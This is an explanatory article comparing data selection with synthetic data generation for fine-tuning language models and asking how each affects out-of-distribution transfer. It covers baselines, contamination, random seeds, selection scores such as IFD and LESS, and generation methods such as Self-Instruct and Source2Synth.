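# Data selection versus synthetic data generation for fine-tuning language models: which transfers better to out-of-distribution tasks

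## What is being compared, and what counts as transfer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text before it. It learns most of what it can do in pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on far less data, from a few hundred to about a hundred thousand examples, each pairing a question with the answer the developer wants.

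Fine-tuning usually makes a model better at questions like those in its training set. On the other questions users ask, the model may improve, stay the same, or get worse. Developers can influence this through their choice of training examples, which they mainly get by selecting from existing data or having a model write new ones.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the model that makes an average over the training examples as small as possible. With k examples, each a question q and a wanted answer a, that average is

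$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and p for the probabilities the model assigns. L falls as the model gives more probability to the target answers. L doesn't include questions outside the training set, so any change in the model's answers to them is a by-product of training.

### Selecting examples and generating them

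Data selection keeps part of a pool of existing examples that a developer could train on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) splits every selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep, drop or repeat the example. The utility function can be as crude as checking whether a text has more than ten tokens. Some methods look for examples that resemble a target, which the developer may specify with a query set, a few examples of the task the model will eventually face. Others try to preserve coverage by removing near-duplicates, so that a small training set still represents most of the range of possible inputs. Still others select by how hard an example is for the model being trained, using a proxy such as the model's uncertainty about the answer.

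In synthetic data generation, a teacher model writes new questions, new answers or both, and a student model trains on them. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it can also be the student itself before fine-tuning. Unlike selection, generation can produce examples that aren't in the existing pool, but the teacher's abilities limit what it can produce, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

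In practice, data selection and synthetic data generation overlap. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They translated questions and final answers from public English datasets, had commercial models generate the reasoning in between, and selected only the reasoning that led to the correct answer.

### Kinds of shift

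An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data. Typically a researcher splits one dataset at random, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from the training data in topic, format, difficulty or source. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines a shift as a difference between two datasets' joint distributions p(x, y) over inputs x and outputs y. Because p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the datasets can differ in which inputs appear, which output is correct for a given input, or both.

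That definition covers very different kinds of shift. In a topic shift, the task stays the same but the subject matter changes, as when a model trained to judge the sentiment of product reviews is tested on reviews of products launched later. A format shift changes how the question or answer looks. In a difficulty shift, the model is trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones. The largest shift is to an entirely new task.

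Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test sets that differ in various ways. One pair goes from ordinary instructions to instructions with a comma after every word, another from easy visual-pattern puzzles to much harder ones, and a third from Python programming to US history. After training only on the first set in each pair, LLaMA-30B scored 75% on the hard puzzles and 84% on the history questions. The model only had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would give 50%, and a model that must write its own answers may behave differently.

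A format shift can be mistaken for a loss of ability. In the Greek study, all twelve fine-tuned versions that the researchers checked scored about 3 points lower than the original model on commonsense questions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

### Out of which distribution?

It is hard to say which tasks are new to a model pretrained on much of the web. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, only on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title. They then gave it varied ordinary instructions and had a judge model compare its answers with those of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on about a thousand varied instructions. The model fine-tuned on poems would write a recipe when asked for one, and it won 22.9% of the comparisons, up from 2.4% before any fine-tuning.

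The poems cannot have taught the model how to write recipes. Recipes were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, but not for the pretraining, and the poems mostly brought out an ability the model already had. Not all data has this effect. A version fine-tuned on chess games answered nearly everything with more chess and won 2.1% of comparisons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. For example, a programming request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the model has the knowledge but isn't following the instruction, which needs a different remedy from missing knowledge.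 The definition is sensible but often impossible to apply, because many developers do not disclose their pretraining data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that a drop in a pretrained model's score may therefore reflect the test's distance from all the data the model has seen, rather than its distance from the fine-tuning set.

One way to know what is new to a model is to control everything it reads. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a small character-level model trained from scratch on simple GPT-4 stories that should contain no typing errors, so misspelled words should be new to it. But such a model has little in common with the models people use. For those, OOD nearly always means different from the fine-tuning set, and a good score on an OOD test may reflect pretraining as much as the new examples.

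### Answers the student would not have written

Distance from a distribution can also refer to how much a training answer differs from what the student would have produced. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the student assigns to each token. A perplexity of 1 means that the student assigned probability 1 to every token.

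Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured this for Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The human-written solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for the model's own correct solutions. Fine-tuning on the human solutions lowered the model's scores on other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, by an average of 35% relative to its scores before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on its own solutions raised them by 3%. The researchers then fine-tuned on the human solutions again, but excluded from the training objective the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on other tasks without using any generated data.

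*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the harm to a narrower group of tokens, "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expects a different token from the one in the training answer. Masking these tokens also nearly removed the forgetting.

If generated data does better than selected data on an OOD test, the cause may be its content (new topics, new kinds of question) or simply that models learn more easily from a model's prose than from a person's. A comparison that changes both at once cannot show which is responsible. It is also unclear how much it helps a student to train on its own outputs. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a method that does this taught new facts better than fine-tuning on expert answers did, 89% against 80%, with a wider gap on OOD questions. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which varied only whose outputs the student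 trained on, found no consistent advantage for the student's own, either in final in-distribution accuracy or in how much the student forgot.

### Three comparisons

Showing that a training set transfers requires comparing the fine-tuned model with three others on the same out-of-distribution test: the model before fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on a randomly selected dataset of equal size, and one fine-tuned using the rival approach on the same budget.

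Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning shows whether the training helped. Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022 that few studies of fine-tuned models made this comparison, even where it was easy. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), Qwen-2-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning on generated mathematics problems. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of all the MATH problems and from wrong to right on only about 2.6%. A high OOD score, on the other hand, may already have been high before fine-tuning. Across the 69 pairs that Clymer and colleagues tested, accuracy after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks the less surprising response.

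A random baseline is a subset of the same size as the selected one, drawn at random from the pool. Without it, a good result for the selected subset may only show that the pool was larger than it needed to be. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rated 62,562 reasoning examples by how much trial, error and correction they showed, and trained a model on the top 15,607. It scored 69.5%. Training on all the examples also gave 69.5%, and training on 15,607 random ones gave 69.0%. They had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

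Comparing the two approaches requires a fixed amount of training that both may use. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, allowed 10,000 examples for a language-inference task, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They added up to 500 selected or generated examples per answer category and removed the same number at random, which kept the size of the set and the balance of answers constant. Each approach improved results on different tests. Limiting the number of examples doesn't account for the compute needed to make them, which can be large. Wu and colleagues spent at least two days of GPU time generating and filtering the model's own solutions to MATH, but under ten minutes computing which human-written tokens to mask.

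Suppose a developer runs all of this and gets the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Training set | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 70 | 62 |
| 10,000 random examples from the pool | 88 | 53 |
| 10,000 selected examples | 89 | 58 |
| 10,000 generated examples | 87 | 57 |

Selection beats the random baseline by five points on the OOD test, but both score below the original model, selection by four points and the baseline by nine. A report with only the two middle rows could truthfully claim an improvement in OOD accuracy without showing that fine-tuning reduced it. Selection's smaller loss helps a developer who needs the 19 points on the in-distribution test, but one who cares mostly about unfamiliar questions should keep the original model or change the recipe.

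### Contamination and random seeds

Even a full table can mislead if the training data contains test questions, a problem called test contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists three sources: web pages that quote the questions, public datasets that include test portions, and synthetic data that a model built from benchmark problems. It reports a search of the training data for any run of eight tokens shared with a test question, which found matches in 0.026% of documents in the worst-affected part. Such a search will miss questions that a teacher has reworded. Test questions in the pretraining data can raise the scores in every row of the table, including the first, and Stacey and colleagues concede that this may have happened with their models, whereas contamination through the teacher raises only the score in the generated row.

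Results also depend on the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The one-point gap between selected and generated data in the table would therefore mean little after a single run of each. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that detecting a true difference of 3.2 points against that much noise would take about 40 runs per method. A developer can't choose a good seed in advance either, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found no seed that did best across tasks.

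OOD scores can vary far more between training runs than in-distribution scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, on the same natural language inference data. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test. On a test of whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For this reason, Stacey and colleagues averaged five runs per method, but their best selection method's gain on the harder tests became statistically significant only with twenty runs.

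## How selection and generation change a training set

Selecting examples by score can also shift the mix of topics, lengths and formats in the training set in ways the developer didn't plan.

### Ratings from a judge model

The simplest score is a grade. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, started from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples whose answers came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They prompted ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the examples at or above a threshold:

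$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

Here V is the pool, G(x) is the judge's rating and τ is the threshold. The researchers chose τ = 4.5 after looking at the spread of ratings, and 9,229 examples passed, about 18% of the pool. Lowering the threshold by half a point, to 4.0, raises that to about 39,000, or three quarters of the pool.

Such grades are coarse. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, gets finer grades by having the judge compare versions of the same example. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each question five times, making it more complex each time. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. The researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-1 7B, to predict these complexity scores, so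 that it could grade a pool of 300,000 examples without further calls to ChatGPT. They built a second scorer for answer quality in the same way, from answers that ChatGPT had improved over five rounds. The final score is the product of the two:

$$s = c \times q$$

where c is complexity and q is quality. Multiplying favours examples that do reasonably well on both counts. A complexity of 5 with a quality of 2 gives 10, while 4 and 4 give 16.

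Neither method adjusts for the model being trained. A judge would pick the same examples for a weak model and a strong one, even though the strong one may already answer most of those questions well.

### Loss and perplexity

The student's own predictions supply a score that does depend on the student. For a question q and an answer a of T tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(a \mid q) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

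where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before the t-th. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, so ranking by loss and ranking by perplexity give the same order. Many methods use either as a proxy for difficulty.

It is less obvious which end of the ranking to keep. Zhang and Gross (2026) argue in *PPL-Factory* that the student gains little from answers it already predicts well, while the answers with the highest loss include noise and wrong labels. Their rule therefore depends on how much of the pool the developer can use. With a large share, the developer keeps the easier examples. With a smaller share, the developer keeps examples from the middle of the ranking, and with a very small one, draws at random from a middle band so that the few examples still cover a range of inputs.

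They also adapt the score to mathematics, where an answer consists of a stretch of reasoning and a short result. They compute the loss on each part separately, rescale each to show how far it lies from the pool's average, and combine them:

$$s = \tilde{\ell}_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,\tilde{\ell}_{\text{result}}$$

The smaller weight keeps a result of a few tokens from dominating the score.

Short answers also distort plain perplexity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity typically had very short answers. This is partly because a single unlikely token raises the perplexity of a short answer more than that of a long one. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.05 and that token is the whole answer, the perplexity is 20. If the same token is in a 100-token answer whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.14.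 A developer who keeps the highest-perplexity examples may think they are selecting difficult examples when they are mostly selecting short ones.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Loss also mixes up two reasons why an answer might be hard to predict. The student may have trouble using the question, or the answer may simply contain unusual text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, separate the two by computing the loss on the answer twice, once with the question in front of it and once without. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio:

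$$\mathrm{IFD}(q,a) = \frac{\ell(a \mid q)}{\ell(a)}$$

If the loss is 1.2 without the question and 0.6 with it, IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the question hardly helped, which Li, Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model finds the instruction hard to follow. A value above 1 means that the question made the answer less predictable, so they treat the pair as mismatched and discard it. They keep the examples with the highest scores below 1, usually the top 5% or 10% of the pool.

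A model that has only been pretrained may not treat a question as something to answer, which would make its scores unreliable. The method therefore first fine-tunes the model for one pass over 1,000 varied examples, then uses it to compute IFD.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use the name IFD for a ratio of perplexities, $e^{\ell(a \mid q) - \ell(a)}$, instead of a ratio of losses. Both ratios exceed 1 for the same examples, so they reject the same mismatched pairs, but they can rank the remaining examples in opposite orders. Suppose one example has a loss of 0.2 with the question and 0.4 without it, and another has losses of 1.2 and 2.0. The second is harder by the ratio of losses (0.6 against 0.5), but the first is harder by the ratio of perplexities (0.82 against 0.45). Two studies that report selecting by IFD may therefore have trained on rather different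 data.

Han and Huang go on to use IFD to measure how much one example helps with others. They place a candidate in the prompt in front of a related example b and record how far the IFD of b falls:

$$\mathrm{ICI}_{i \to b} = \mathrm{IFD}(b) - \mathrm{IFD}(b \mid \text{candidate } i)$$

They average this "in-context influence" over several such examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the candidate less. They also compared the IFD ranking with a ranking by the unweighted version of this influence. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 10.1% on one dataset and 14.4% on another, compared with the roughly 10% expected from unrelated rankings. At least at the top of the rankings, the hardest examples are mostly not the ones that help most with others.

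### Entropy

Loss depends on which token the training answer contains. Entropy ignores that and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens in its vocabulary, v:

$$H(q,a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid q, a_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid q, a_{<t})$$

A position contributes 0 if the model assigns all probability to one next token, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it splits the probability evenly between two. In the "confident conflicts" described earlier, entropy is low but loss is high, so a rule that keeps low-entropy examples can let these harmful tokens in.

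As with perplexity, a developer can keep the lowest, middle or highest values. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, rank by a change in entropy instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a random tenth of the pool and compute

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

for every example. They also compute the change in loss and drop the tenth of the pool at each extreme. From the rest they keep the examples with the lowest ΔH. In general instruction data, the light fine-tuning lowered entropy on almost every example, so the rule picks those where it fell least. In mathematics, entropy rose on about half the examples, and the rule picks those where it rose most. Su and colleagues suggest that good reasoning data preserves a variety of solution paths. That is a reading of the pattern and not something the entropy figures establish.

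### Similarity to a query set

None of the scores so far requires the developer to say what the model is for. A query set adds that information. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The developer converts every example into a list of numbers (an embedding), chooses a similarity measure, and keeps the pool examples most similar to the queries.

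RDS+, from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, takes its embeddings from inside a language model. As the model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, and the lists at the last layer are the final hidden states, $h_i$. RDS+ averages them over the L tokens of the example, question and answer together, with weights that grow along the text:

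$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}$$

In a three-token text the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count for more because the model processes text from left to right, so only the later hidden states can reflect the whole example. The score for a query v and a pool example d is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

$$S[v,d] = \frac{e_v \cdot e_d}{\lVert e_v \rVert\, \lVert e_d \rVert}$$

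The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The query sets can be tiny, and Ivison and colleagues used only eight worked problems to represent GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school mathematics.

Ma and colleagues see a weakness in raw activations. A single unit in a network may be active for unrelated things, such as academic citations and web server requests, which makes unrelated texts look alike. They pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each entry should correspond to one concept. They average the queries' lists into a single list u and compare it with a pool example's list z by generalised Jaccard similarity:

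$$\delta(z,u) = \frac{\sum_k \min(z_k, u_k)}{\sum_k \max(z_k, u_k)}$$

For (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3), this gives 0.4. Averaging the queries saves computation, but if the target has several distinct parts, the average may not be close to any of them.

### Estimated influence on the loss

Two texts can resemble each other without teaching the same thing. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, instead estimate how much training on a pool example z would lower the loss on a query z′. The estimate relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. In its plainest form, a training step on z moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient:

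$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

For a small step, the loss on the query changes by approximately the change in the parameters multiplied by the query's own gradient:

$$\ell(z';\theta') - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta \,\langle \nabla \ell(z';\theta), \nabla \ell(z;\theta)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps with z also helps with z′, even if the texts look different.

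LESS changes this in two ways. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients, so the researchers replace the gradient of z with Adam's actual update, Γ. They also found that long answers have smaller gradients, because each is an average over many tokens, and that the dot product therefore heavily favoured short examples. Cosine similarity removes the effect of size. The score adds up the result over N passes through the data, with $\bar\eta_i$ the average step size and $\theta_i$ the parameters after pass i:

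$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The score is supposed to choose the training data, but the parameters $\theta_i$ it uses depend on that data. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the pool, saving the model after each pass. To make the gradients small enough to store, they use LoRA in the warm-up, which trains a small add-on while leaving the original parameters fixed. This cuts the gradient of Llama-2-7B to less than 2% of the model's size. A random projection then compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.

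When the target has several parts, such as questions in nine languages, LESS averages the query gradients within each part, gives each pool example its best score over the parts, and keeps the top 5%. Ma and colleagues object that the loss on a handful of queries can poorly predict how the model performs after fine-tuning, which makes the selections unstable. LESS also uses only a first-order estimate. It omits the second derivatives of the loss that appear in older influence formulas, which Zhang and Gross list alongside scores that take less computation.

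### Clustering and coverage

Scoring examples one at a time does not account for repetition. If the pool contains ten near-copies of an excellent example, all ten get nearly the same high score, and a rule that selects the highest-scoring examples keeps all ten.

Clustering is one remedy. The K-means algorithm divides embeddings into K groups by repeatedly assigning each example j, with embedding $h_j$, to the nearest group centre,

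$$\text{cluster}(j) = \arg\min_k \lVert h_j - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

and then moving each centre $\mu_k$ to the average of its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples for their warm-up this way, drawing ten from each of 100 clusters. When they built whole training sets by clustering alone, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on random examples. A likely reason is that a random sample of a large pool already covers its main regions, and clustering does nothing to remove bad examples.

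The other remedy is to filter while selecting. DEITA goes down the list from the highest score and adds an example x to the chosen set S only if

$$\max_{x' \in S} \cos(e_x, e_{x'}) < \tau$$

with τ = 0.9. (The paper calls this quantity a distance, but the rule works only if it is a similarity.) Han and Huang apply the same test. The filter costs little and leaves the score in charge of everything except near-duplicates.

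The scores also differ in what a developer must have and compute:

| Score | Needed besides the pool | Computation for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rating | A strong judge model | One call to the judge |
| Perplexity | The student | One pass through the student |
| IFD | The student after a warm-up | Two passes, with and without the question |
| Entropy difference | The student before and after a warm-up | One pass through each version |
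| RDS+ | A query set and any suitable language model | One pass, then a comparison with each query |
| LESS | A query set and saved warm-up models | A forward and a backward pass through each saved model |

Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring a pool with LESS takes four and a half times the compute of RDS+ or perplexity, and they did not run LESS on their full pool of 5.8 million examples. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Take the essence and discard the dross*, reviewed a dozen selection studies and found a similar trade-off, in which methods with more targeted measures of quality got more out of each example but were less feasible to apply.

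### Turning pairwise scores into a dataset

Judge ratings and perplexity give each example one score, so a developer can sort the pool and take the top examples. RDS+ gives each example one score per query. Ivison and colleagues combine these scores with a round-robin rule, which cycles through the queries and adds the highest-scoring example for each until the budget runs out.

Suppose the query set has an arithmetic problem (query 1) and a request to rewrite an email (query 2), and the pool has four candidates. The scores are invented:

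| | A: arithmetic problem set in an email | B: arithmetic problem | C: algebra exercise | D: request to draft a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Query 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With a budget of three, the rule runs as follows:

1. Query 1 takes A, its best match at 0.90.
2. Query 2 also scores A highest, but A is already in the set, so it takes D at 0.55.
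3. Query 1 takes B at 0.85, and the set is full: A, D and B.

Averaging the two rows would give A 0.75, B 0.60, C 0.50 and D 0.475, so A, B and C would be selected. Taking each candidate's best score, as LESS does across the parts of its target, selects the same three. Both methods exclude the only letter-writing example because the scores for query 1 are higher across most of the table.

This also happens with real scores. Ivison and colleagues found that similarities to GSM8K queries were consistently higher than similarities to queries from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, so a set chosen by average score would consist mostly of mathematics. When they select for several tasks at once, they take each example's best score within each task, then pick the highest-scoring examples for each task in turn.

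The second step of the worked example corrects the researchers' basic rule, which, as printed, blocks a chosen example only for the query that chose it. Under that rule, query 2 would add A again, making the set A, A and B. The researchers mention removing duplicates only for the version with several tasks. The basic rule also gives every query an equal number of turns, however poor its matches. If nothing in the pool resembled an email, query 2 would still fill its places with the closest examples it could find.

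### New answers, rephrased questions and new questions

Generation starts from a seed set, usually a few existing questions. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, sort the common methods by what the model rewrites. If q is a seed question, T(q) is the teacher's answer to it, and R and N are prompts that make a model rephrase a question or invent a new one, the three kinds of training example are:

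$$\begin{aligned}
\text{new answer:} &\quad (q,\; T(q))\\
\text{rephrased question:} &\quad (R(q),\; T(R(q)))\\
\text{new question:} &\quad (N(q),\; T(N(q)))
\end{aligned}$$

The running example is the question "How many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day?" For a new answer, the teacher model generates an explanation of day and night that ends with the answer, one rotation. Because the researchers sample with some randomness, repeating the question produces a different explanation. The rephrased question is about the number of rotations within a 24-hour period and has the same answer. The new question is how many times the Moon rotates while orbiting the Earth twice, which has a different answer.

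In terms of the joint distribution p(x) p(y | x), generating new answers changes only the outputs. Rephrasing questions changes the wording of the inputs, and writing new questions can change their content. Chan and colleagues count one model call for each new answer and two for each rephrased or new question, because the model has to write the question before answering it. In their experiments, new answers were the best use of a small number of calls per seed question, but new questions overtook them as the number grew. With 100 seed questions, this happened at between 27 and 51 calls per seed, because by then another answer to the same question added little.

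Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, took the writing of new questions much further, using GPT-3 to produce data for its own fine-tuning. They started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, and repeated four steps:

1. They put eight task instructions into a prompt, six from people and two from the model's earlier output, and had GPT-3 write more.
2. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a short list of possible answers.
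3. GPT-3 wrote inputs and answers. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match, because the usual order produced lopsided data. When it wrote the inputs for a grammar-checking task first, for example, nearly all the sentences were grammatical.
4. A filter removed malformed examples and any instruction whose word overlap with an existing one reached 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The survivors joined the set from which the next prompt drew.

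Self-Instruct's generation loop started with 175 instructions and produced 52,445, with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%.

Self-Instruct mainly widens the range of tasks, while Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM models, makes existing tasks harder. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who reuse its prompts for their complexity scorer, Evol-Instruct has a model add constraints to a question, deepen it, make it more concrete or add reasoning steps, and then repeat the process on the result. For example, "Name three rivers in France" might become "Name three rivers in France that flow into the Atlantic, in order of length", and further rounds could add a comparison or a calculation. The topic usually stays close to the original.

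### Generation from source documents

A teacher model that writes from memory can invent facts, so grounded generation gives it a document or table to work from. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023), a model takes a human-written web page, writes an instruction that the page would answer well, and then selects the best of the resulting pairs. The student therefore trains on answers written by people.

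*Source2Synth* (Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues, 2025) generates questions that require a fact from each of two Wikipedia articles. In the paper's example, the method picks an entity, Apollo 11, from the article on the Moon, and the model writes a question with that answer, "Which spaceflight first landed humans on the Moon?" The method then finds a related article that also mentions Apollo 11, the one on Neil Armstrong, and the model writes a second question about the mission, "Who was its commander?" The model merges the two into a single question that never names Apollo 11, such as "Who commanded the spaceflight that first landed humans on the Moon?" The training example includes the two smaller questions as a chain of reasoning.

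For questions about tables, the model first proposes an interesting fact to look up, such as which country had the most arrivals in 2012. It writes a query for that fact in SQL, a database query language, and translates the query into an ordinary question. The program runs the query on the real table to get the answer, so the answer does not depend on the model's memory or arithmetic.

### Checking the answers

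How much checking a generated set needs depends on how accurate the teacher is at the task. Chan and colleagues' teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, correctly answered 94.6% of test questions in grade-school mathematics but only 77.3% in SQL writing. If it does about as well on the training questions, unchecked data would contain roughly one wrong answer in twenty for mathematics and nearly one in four for SQL.

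One way to check generated solutions is to discard those that disagree with a known correct answer, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did with their Greek reasoning data. This works for existing questions and for rephrasings that preserve the answer, but a newly invented question has no reference answer. For such questions, Lupidi and colleagues fine-tune a model on half of their generated data and have it attempt the other half. They discard any example whose recorded answer the model fails to reproduce in three tries. This check removed about 13% of the two-article questions but 73% of the table questions.

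Keeping an example only if the model gives the recorded answer at least once in three tries removes hard questions along with wrong ones. If each try independently gives that answer with probability p, the example is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 99.9% for p = 0.9, 87.5% for p = 0.5, and 27% for p = 0.1. Correct but difficult questions are therefore likely to be removed, which matters if the data is meant to prepare a model for tests harder than its training set. Checking for agreement also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

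Execution is a stricter check. A program can run generated code against tests, or run a generated SQL query and discard it if it is invalid. But a successful run shows only that the code does something. If the model writes a question about 2012 and a query that reads the 2011 column, the query will run and return the wrong answer.

For essays, advice and most open-ended questions, there is nothing to execute and often no single correct answer, so a judge has to assess the response. The AlpaGasus filter is in effect a check of this kind. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger teachers produce eloquent but incorrect responses that people find harder to detect, and a judge model may share the teacher's blind spots. They also ran the filter on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, and it passed 2,996, about a fifth, which is much the same share as for the model-written Alpaca answers.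 The pass rates alone cannot show whether the human answers were just as poor or the judge's scores reflect something besides accuracy.

Chan and colleagues found that the choice of model for writing new questions affected the student more than checking answers did. When they replaced the question writer with the much weaker Llama 2 7B, the student's accuracy at 10,000 examples fell by about 15%. Rephrasing still worked well with the same model.

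### What each approach can and cannot change

Selection amounts to reweighting. If $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ is the share of example x in the pool, the selected set has the distribution

$$p_{\text{selected}}(x) = \frac{w(x)\, p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{\sum_{x'} w(x')\, p_{\text{pool}}(x')}$$

for some weight w(x) that is never negative. Zhang and Gross derive a formula of this form for the ideal mix of easy and hard examples, with a weight that grows exponentially with each example's usefulness. Whatever the weight, anything with a share of zero in the pool still has a share of zero afterwards.

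Within that limit, the reweighting can be drastic. The larger pool that Ivison and colleagues used has 5,817,792 examples, of which 20,022, or 0.34%, come from Code Alpaca, a set of programming exercises. A developer who wants 10,000 examples could take them all from Code Alpaca, but in a set of 326,000, Code Alpaca can supply at most 6% unless examples repeat. The more strongly a selection favours one kind of data, the sooner that data runs out, which is one reason selected sets tend to be small.

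Selecting data by a score can also change the mix of topics, even when the score isn't meant to measure topic. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD selected heavily from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, while high perplexity selected heavily from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks. Both scores are supposed to measure difficulty, but using either would also change the format and source of the training data, which could explain any change in OOD test results.

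Generation can add examples unlike any in the existing pool. A teacher model can write programming exercises in a language that no existing example uses, and it can keep writing until the budget is spent. Self-Instruct expanded its set of seed instructions 300-fold. But the new examples reflect the teacher's habits and errors. The teacher's tendency to write grammatical sentences for the grammar-checking task is a small example, and the researchers had to notice it before they could correct it. Source documents can reduce factual errors, although the questions about them still come from the model. The documents also limit the range of examples. Lupidi and colleagues drew their 1,250 two-article training questions from only 50 Wikipedia articles.

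Selection also keeps the original wording of an answer, whereas most generation replaces it with model-written text. This difference is often smaller in practice, because the pools already contain so much text that models generated earlier for other purposes. Every answer that AlpaGasus could select came from text-davinci-003. In the pool of 5.8 million, about 71% of the examples come from Open Orca, a dataset of GPT-written answers to FLAN tasks.

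## What learning theory and toy problems predict

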